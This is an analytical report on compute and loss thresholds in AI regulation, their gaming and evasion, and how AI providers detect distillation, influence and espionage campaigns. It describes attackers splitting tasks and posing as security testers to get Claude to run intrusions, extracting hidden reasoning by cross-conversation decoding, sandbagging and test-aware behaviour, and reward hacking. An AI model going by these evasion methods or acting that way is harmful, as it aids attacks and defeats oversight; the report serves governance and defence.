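The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its number of users.

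California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model they release, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ and takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

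The state laws add a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. In California, only developers above it must publish a detailed framework for managing catastrophic risks. This exempts a university or a young company that trains one large model. It also exempts a company that has raised $5 billion from investors but has almost no sales, even if its model is as capable as any other. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a developer can't avoid the requirement by splitting into subsidiaries.

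The laws also differ on which operations count. California counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good answers) and other material changes. The European count includes generating artificial training data, which California's definition doesn't list. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, 0.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The total is 11.5 × 10²⁵ by the European method but 9.5 × 10²⁵ on a narrow reading of California's definition, just below the state's threshold.

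### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute as a first filter mostly on practical grounds. Duties can begin before the model exists, because a developer can estimate its compute in advance. Compute also tracks cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Few organisations can spend that much on one model, and those that can are also able to afford some administrative costs of compliance.

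A developer also has a reason not to game the count. If more compute produces a better model, staying below the threshold means selling a worse one. This argument depends on how closely capability follows compute.

The thresholds covered few models at first, but the number is growing. Robi Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a 2025 count of over 30 models trained at the scale of GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

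Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models per year. But a moving threshold rises whenever somebody trains a larger model, even if the models just below the threshold have become more dangerous.

### What the count leaves out

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. One of her examples was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model released the year before. By the standard formula, training the smaller model took about a fifth as much compute.

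The research group Epoch AI, in a post written with Google DeepMind policy staff, explains why the relation has weakened. When European officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers have since found that teaching a model to reason, mainly through reinforcement learning, can improve it much more per operation than pre-training does. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 48 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. The reasoning model o1, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent extra compute, answered 77 percent. Using the same extra compute for pre-training would have made almost no difference.

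A threshold on total operations counts both kinds of training equally. A regulator could give reasoning training more weight, but Epoch AI points out that nobody knows the right weights, and that they may depend on how good the underlying model is.

Distillation creates a different gap, because most policies count only the compute used in the student model's own training. A developer could train one very large model, which the law would cover, and then use it to produce several capable students below the threshold. In an early demonstration, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with only 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. According to Epoch AI, current rules also leave out the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, which take a lot of compute to build.

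Capability can also rise after training ends. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that this undermines rules based on training compute, because users can get better results by letting a model work on a question for longer. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles in December 2024, the model solved 76 percent of them on one setting and 88 percent when it used about 170 times as much compute per puzzle, with no further training.

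Barnett (2026) gives a partial answer in *The Closing Window*. If a model becomes dangerous only when it uses an enormous amount of computing per question, perhaps only large data centres can supply that much, and governments can monitor those. Monitoring data centres wouldn't address access to tools such as web search and programming environments, which can improve a model's results with little extra computing.

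### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used considerably fewer. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish announced this on social media and chief science officer Jared Kaplan repeated it in an essay. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

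This is strong evidence against using 10²⁶ as the only test of which models matter. California's duties depend on each model's own training compute, so a company may have to report on one model but not on another that is nearly as capable. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on this threshold alone.

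The disclosure leaves open whether the strongest models exceeded the threshold. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's two largest model lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Nesov also guessed that one of the smaller Opus models had learned partly from a larger model. If so, the smaller model's training-compute count would leave out much of the compute behind its abilities, which is the problem with distillation that Epoch AI describes.

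Outsiders had also overestimated the training compute. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and lowered the estimate after the announcement. A regulator using the original estimate would have wrongly placed the models above California's threshold. An outsider would need records of chip use to calculate the real figure, and laboratories normally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

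Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden small developers and favour rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Two days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that the gap was less than tenfold for most of its recent models.

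At the prices assumed above, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which many companies can afford, so Sacks has a point about the compute threshold by itself. A revenue test would answer most of the objection, because a company with $20 million in sales could train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and still not count as a large developer.

### A fixed threshold and better algorithms

Kaplan attributes the low numbers to better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on one scale to compare models from different years. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold per year.

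A capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/6ᵗ operations after *t* years. A capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take fewer than 10²⁵, the European threshold, after about 15 months. After two years it would take 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, so a new model with that capability would also be far below California's threshold.

Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain that run from threefold to sixtyfold, and the result depends heavily on which is right.

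| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years for what first took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² |

If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a sixth each year, legislators would have to halve the threshold about every five months to keep covering that capability. California's technology department reviews the definitions once a year, but changing them takes a new law, while the European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. Even if the threshold were cut every year, it would be six times too high just before each cut.

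Lowering a compute threshold also brings in models that nobody needs to worry about. GPT-4, from 2023, is above the European threshold, but it is much weaker than the leading Claude models of 2026, some of which used less than five times as much compute. A regulator could exempt old models by name or date, but that wouldn't help a developer with inefficient methods who uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model.

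Kaplan expects the gap to keep widening. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer with no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The prediction comes from a company with an interest in how governments regulate it, but Anthropic's 2026 models are evidence for the prediction.

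Barnett considers how better algorithms would affect a much stricter policy, an international ban on training above a compute threshold. The ban would work only if dangerous models needed large, monitored clusters of chips and every model below the threshold were safe. Better algorithms make both conditions less likely to hold. Counting compute would be useless if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model.

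Barnett therefore argues that a lasting ban would also have to restrict research into more efficient training, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. A content-blind rule would then depend on officials judging the content of research, which is difficult and intrusive.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing limits on a different number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers measure it after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. For each token in the text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is an average over all the tokens:

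loss = average of −ln *p*

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 90 percent would have a loss of 0.11. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and equals *e* raised to that power.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

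OpenAI may reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 per year until early 2026 and then by 0.156 per year, about seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At the recent rate, the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

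A loss limit corrects the main fault of a compute threshold, because a developer whose better algorithm reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute still reaches the limit. Loss is also slightly less content-blind than compute, since a model trained on gibberish would predict real text very badly. Applying the limit still doesn't require anyone to judge what the model knows or what it could do with that knowledge.

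#### A lower loss but a weaker model

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it misses everything a model learns during reinforcement learning. The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's figures, which Anthropic compared with scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number.

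| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A compute threshold could easily have led to the same mistake, since GPT-4.5 was the larger model, and larger models usually take more compute to train.

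Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The two companies' loss figures can't be compared, because each company measured its models on its own data and in its own units.

Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to indicate its minimum capability but not its maximum. A very low loss is therefore good evidence that a model deserves attention, but a higher loss isn't evidence that the model is safe.

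#### Making the loss look worse

A developer near a limit on how low its model's loss may go would want the measured loss to be higher than necessary. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z would make its average loss infinite.

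An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but ordinary design choices can have a similar effect. A developer might train for a goal other than predicting the next token, or choose training data whose format differs from that of the test. There might be good reasons for these choices, so the auditor couldn't always tell whether the developer was gaming the test. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to reveal any ability the developer has hidden.

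The way models split text into tokens can distort comparisons of their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 30. If one splits the sentence into 25 tokens and the other into 40, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.75. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix this particular problem.

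Kaplan's argument about incentives is harder to answer. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer can raise it with almost no penalty as long as the final product stays good. To get a lower score on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test, which is riskier.

Kaplan also expects a loss limit to push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, the smallest scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

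Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but would still support a loss limit. They think auditors would catch the worst gaming, and that developers could add limits on reinforcement learning later. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, progress could catch up very quickly.

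### Chips redesigned to fit export limits

The longest record of gaming a compute limit comes from export controls. The US government restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China based on each chip's performance. Its October 2022 rule covered chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

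Nvidia's A100 had a processing score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a legal alternative with the same processing score that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The slower exchange made it harder to train a very large model on many chips at once.

Nvidia made the H800, a version of its newer H100, in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 was among the strongest openly available models when DeepSeek released it in December 2024.

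The government revised the rule in October 2023, dropping the data-exchange condition and adding a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing score of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 threshold for part of the new rule. That score was only about 15 percent of the H100's, so the revised limit had much more effect than the earlier one. But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. A limit on raw processing restricts less as more capability comes from long reasoning after training. In April 2025, the government started requiring licences for the H20 too, but it agreed that summer to let sales resume.

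These redesigns are gaming rather than evasion, because Nvidia openly did what the rules permitted. They also show that a rule's effect depends heavily on which quantities it limits. The first rule let a company keep nearly all of a chip's value by changing one specification that mattered only in large clusters. The second forced a real reduction in training performance but still didn't limit memory speed.

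### Training split across many sites

A developer could also try to hide a training run by splitting it among several cloud providers, so that none of them handles enough of it to notice. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to breaking up bank transactions to stay below the amount that a bank must report. Account splitting uses the same idea.

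The European and Californian thresholds apply to the total compute used in a training run, wherever the chips are, so a developer who splits a run and doesn't report it is breaking the law, but could go undetected. A company that sells access to its model would have trouble explaining where the model came from, so secret training is mainly a concern with criminals and governments.

Large training runs are normally easy to find because they use huge data centres that draw a lot of power. Rahman simulated an attempt to avoid detection by spreading the work over many small sites with ordinary internet connections. The simulation assumed that owners had to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, a strict rule that researchers have proposed but that is not in force anywhere.

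| Training compute | Where the threshold comes from | Cost of hardware | Equivalent compute in an efficient data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Proposed international ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column shows how much compute an efficient data centre would need to train an equally good model. Splitting the work becomes very wasteful at large scales because the sites can exchange only limited information and each can hold only a model of limited size. Someone who spent $3.8 billion to pass 10²⁶ in secret would get a model that an efficient data centre could match with about a fifth of that compute. Evading the European threshold is much cheaper, costing about three times as much as doing the same training in one place.

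Rahman's highest figures are the least certain. The largest real training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of 10²⁶. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and can work undetected for up to two years. Rahman thinks shorter runs would still exceed the thresholds.

Better algorithms make the cheaper rows of the table more worrying. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, then in about 15 months, hiding the training of a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would cost tens of millions of dollars rather than billions. Anthropic's disclosure therefore alarmed backslashN, who sees it as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replied that much depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and estimated that matching Claude Fable 5 would still take about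 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods.

#### Finding the hidden sites

Rahman rated six possible countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments, and by the burden on everybody else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
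| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. A registry would record who owns each chip, and a chip's reply to a coded signal could show roughly where it is, since the reply can't travel faster than light. Existing chips can't send such a reply, so the registry would have a gap for as long as they remain useful.

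Counting memory closes a loophole like the one that allowed the A800. Chips with a lot of memory but modest speed can hold a large model while staying below a limit based on speed alone. Rahman estimates that a memory limit would raise the cost of secretly training a 10²⁵ model by about half and require around five times as many sites for a model of equal quality. More sites mean more employees who might talk, more purchases to explain and more places for an inspector to find. The best countermeasures therefore make a secret project large and expensive, even if none can prevent it alone.

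Traffic monitoring works poorly because encryption hides the content and the volume of data is not unusual. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that cloud providers could compare how much data their customers' machines exchange and with whom, but they would have to share customer information.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the strongest sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI runs on ordinary networks of computers and that governing it would require total control of them. This overstates what is needed to enforce the thresholds now in law, which a government can apply to well-known companies without watching every computer. It is a much better argument against a permanent worldwide ban, which would fail if even one hidden project succeeded.

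### What a capability test would need

If neither compute nor loss reliably identifies dangerous models, the alternative is to test what a model can do. Kaplan proposes tracking a broad capability score after all training is complete, testing whether a model can escape monitoring, and measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A developer can count operations in advance, but such a test requires a working model, which somebody could already steal or use inside the company. The strongest models are often not public. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest it had released. A test run only before public release would have come too late to affect the internal use of that model.

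Kaplan therefore wants independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies also wait a set number of days after training before using a new model for AI research, which would give evaluators time to work.

The testers would have to set conditions that don't matter when counting training compute. On the visual puzzles, the early version of o3 could have scored above or below an 80 percent limit depending on how much computing the testers allowed during the test. Tools also affect the score, so a result from March may be wrong by June if the developer has given the same model a better programming environment.

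Testers also need to know that they are seeing a model's full ability. Kaplan's argument that a developer would not want to look weak applies to general ability, which customers pay for. It applies much less to knowledge of pathogens, because a developer could train a model to answer badly there without losing many sales. Testers would have to try to recover the missing ability with further training, as Larsen and colleagues suggest for loss. This would require access to the model's parameters or the developer's cooperation. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

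Finally, somebody has to choose the test questions, decide which answers are dangerous and replace the test when it stops distinguishing between new models. Ho and colleagues note that this happens to most tests within years or even months. The work takes expert judgement, so nobody can do it thoroughly for every model. Compute can still help to decide which models to test, and a low threshold is easier to justify for that purpose than for a ban. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would spend time and money on a test, while a dangerous model below it might get no outside test.

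## What service providers report about rate limits and abuse

Companies that run public AI models have records that outsiders can't get, and some publish part of what they find. Their reports describe real attackers instead of paid testers, but the companies choose what to include.

### A survey from before ChatGPT

Pfefferkorn asked messaging, social media and other online services which methods they used against abuse. The survey ran from April to June 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It went to 58 people, and the analysis covers 13 respondents from 11 organisations. The smallest service was Lobste.rs, a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users, and the largest was WhatsApp, with about 2 billion.

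All 13 respondents said their services used reports of abuse from users or outsiders. Nine scanned content automatically, and nine used metadata. Seven limited group size, and seven limited sharing or forwarding. All nine services that used metadata tracked IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and the rate of account actions, such as messages sent per minute. They all used metadata to look for spam and bots, but only one used it to look for self-harm.

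Respondents also chose which of three methods was most useful for detecting each of 12 types of abuse. These are the votes for six of the types, leaving out people who didn't know or gave no answer:

| Type of abuse | Content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
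| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Metadata did relatively well on spam and bots, but it didn't rank first outright in any category overall. For bots, it came first only among the nine services that also scanned content, where it got three votes and each of the other methods got two.

Pfefferkorn concluded that content-oblivious methods were more useful than scanning for most kinds of abuse. This conclusion depends on classifying user reports as content-oblivious, and it reverses if they are classified as content-aware. Scanning and user reports together got more votes than metadata for all 12 types of abuse, including six to three on both spam and bots. Comparing the combined votes for two methods with the votes for one exaggerates the gap, but the survey does not support the idea that metadata alone works better than methods that use content.

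There were so few respondents that one changed vote could alter the order in several rows. Most of the companies were American, and many took part because Pfefferkorn or a supervisor had contacts there. The survey also didn't define "most useful", so one person may have chosen the method that caught the most abuse and another the method with the fewest false alarms. User reports can be very inaccurate. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10 percent of the reports were worth acting on.

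User reports, the most popular method in the survey, are much less useful for AI services. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a threatening message has no reason to report the answer, and the eventual victim usually doesn't know which chatbot wrote it. Providers can partly make up for this with tips from outside. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff.

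Metadata analysis can be better applied to chatbots, since their providers also have IP addresses, payment details and request counts. Scanning can be only partly applied, because a provider can compare an uploaded image with a list of known abuse images, but a newly written scam has no earlier copy to match.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation should be one of the easier kinds of abuse to catch by counting requests, because it usually needs many of them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans.

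MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, or almost four-fifths of the total. Moonshot AI had over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek had over 150,000, which is just under 1 percent. The average per account was:

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges

That figure is the total for the whole campaign. A person could send 670 prompts in two weeks while staying within the cap of 50 turns per day that Microsoft once set for Bing. A cap low enough to restrict the campaign's average account would therefore also restrict many ordinary users.

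The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot AI used "hundreds" of accounts, according to Anthropic. If there were 500, each handled about 6,800 exchanges, ten times the overall average. A cap might have slowed those accounts, depending on how long the campaign lasted. But Moonshot could have brought its average down to 670 by using about 5,000 accounts, a quarter of the number one reseller in the same report was running.

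A later case includes dates, so it allows a better estimate. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), Anthropic told two US senators in June 2026 that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Spread evenly over 45 days, that is about 26 exchanges per account per day. Bing's old cap would not have affected the average account. A cap of 13 per day would have halved the campaign's output, but it would also have limited ordinary users to 13 questions a day. The operators could have made up the loss by doubling the number of accounts.

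#### Four prompts per user

An attack on OpenAI's models in July 2026 relied on even less activity per account. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four per user. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign.

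The attackers wanted the model's reasoning, the internal record it produces while working through a task. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this record and encrypts the full version. The attackers copied the encrypted text from one conversation into another and asked the model to decode it and write it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the attackers didn't break the encryption or get into a database.

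No usable rate limit could stop someone who sends two prompts per day. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up checks, monitored its network more closely and fixed the bug that let the model decode text from another conversation. The fix stops the attack however many accounts the attacker has, without counting requests or classifying content, although a new method could still work.

Full reasoning is valuable enough to justify this effort. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on full reasoning and another on the summaries and answers that users normally get. The first copy generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the reasoning therefore reduces what a distiller gains from each answer. If the distiller has to collect more answers to compensate, counting should become more useful too.

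| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, using Claude | 24,000 | 16 million | 670 |
| People linked to Alibaba, using Claude | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,150 in 45 days |
| Extraction of OpenAI's reasoning, 24–25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 in two days |

According to The Hacker News, Google has also reported distillation attacks, which used more than 100,000 prompts to target the reasoning of its Gemini models. That is far fewer prompts than in the attacks on Claude, but Google may have stopped its attackers earlier or counted more narrowly.

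#### Shared subscriptions

Some distillers instead get as much as possible out of each account. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share each one among a team of developers. A cap works better against this method, because a subscription shared by ten people will probably use far more than one used by a single person.

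The agencies recommend watching for three patterns: heavy use relative to the price of the subscription, new accounts that go straight to the maximum, and accounts that process as much as a large company would. All three checks are content-blind and would probably miss an account with 26 exchanges per day.

### The signals that exposed the campaigns

Anthropic found the February campaigns mostly by comparing accounts with each other. Many of the signals it describes don't depend on the content of the prompts.

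| Signal | Kind |
|---|---|
| Several accounts use the same IP addresses | Content-blind |
| Several accounts share payment methods | Content-blind |
| Accounts send requests at coordinated times | Content-blind |
| Traffic moves to a new model soon after its release | Content-blind |
| Thousands of prompts have nearly the same structure | In between |
| Prompts concentrate on one valuable skill, such as coding | Content-aware |
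| Prompts ask Claude to write out its reasoning step by step | Content-aware |

MiniMax was the clearest example of a sudden move to a new model. When Anthropic released one during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try new models on the first day, so this would be weak evidence against a single account, but it is much stronger evidence when thousands of accounts do it together.

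Repetition can also reveal abuse that a single prompt does not. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. A classifier would have no reason to block this prompt on its own, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

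A provider can use the same idea to improve a volume limit by counting prompts across a larger unit than the account, such as a payment card. Suppose that 500 accounts each send 26 prompts per day and use the same card. No single account looks unusual, but the card pays for 13,000 prompts per day. OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction. In early November 2026, it began to restrict how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026).

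Distillers can get around this too. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If a provider bans every account in such a network, it also cuts off customers who had nothing to do with distillation, though they were probably breaking its rules by buying resold access. The US agencies warn that some intermediaries automatically disguise their users' metadata, which leaves the provider with little to examine except the content. Distillers also spread their requests across several AI companies, so each company sees only part of the work. The agencies want model providers, cloud companies and intermediaries to compare their records.

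Content-aware detection can mistake ordinary requests for abuse. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect requests to write out reasoning, but a student who asks for every step of a proof makes a similar request. 新智元 reports that OpenAI tests its defences with six AI models that try different ways of extracting reasoning, while the model under attack has to classify each question as ordinary or an attempt at distillation. Such tests can measure how many attacks succeed, but they also need a good sample of ordinary questions to measure how often the defence refuses students.

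#### Worse answers for suspects

The US agencies also suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This has an advantage over a ban, because a distiller who doesn't notice will keep paying for poor data instead of opening a new account. But the advisory also describes distillers who use quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

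The risk to honest customers is serious because those whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it, and might rely on them. If they got a refusal instead, they would know that something had gone wrong and could complain. Anthropic's hidden safeguards on Fable 5 had the same problem. The company says its countermeasures against distillation should not make the service worse for legitimate customers, but its February report includes no error rate.

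#### Influence campaigns

Providers use similar combinations of signals to detect much lower-volume abuse. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that produced short comments and cartoons criticising US technology policy. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through virtual private networks. Many people do one or both for harmless reasons, so OpenAI also had to look at what the accounts produced.

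OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of the activity it investigates in a "gray zone". People ask ChatGPT to translate a text, modify code or create a website, and the request could be part of a scam or of somebody's job. Reading a single prompt more closely can't show which, because the difference lies in who is asking and what they do with the answer.

### Espionage at several requests per second

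Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an unusually fast spying campaign that year, in which a group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

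At its peak, the group's software made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second. Nobody can type that fast, so the rate was good evidence that the requests were automated. It was much weaker evidence of an attack, because ordinary coding agents work that way too. An ordinary rate limit would not have helped much, since three requests per second is 180 per minute and Anthropic's lowest standard limit for business use of Fable 5.2 is 4,000 per minute.

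Another countable sign Anthropic mentions is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote. This suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. A law firm that uses Claude to search old contracts would show the same imbalance.

Reading individual requests didn't stop the campaign either. The attackers' software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Glukhov and colleagues had described a similar technique, "mosaic prompts", two years earlier, in which harmless parts make up a harmful whole. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences.

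Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It doesn't explain whether the trigger was the volume of requests, their accumulated content or both, so the detection can't be credited to either kind of safeguard. The group had already broken into some of its targets by then. Anthropic spent another ten days investigating the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on a system to detect automated attacks earlier.

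The case supports safeguards that track activity over time, whether they count requests or read them. A per-minute request limit resets too quickly to detect a campaign that lasts for days, and a classifier that checks one task at a time has too little context to detect it.

### Subscribers who reach the limits

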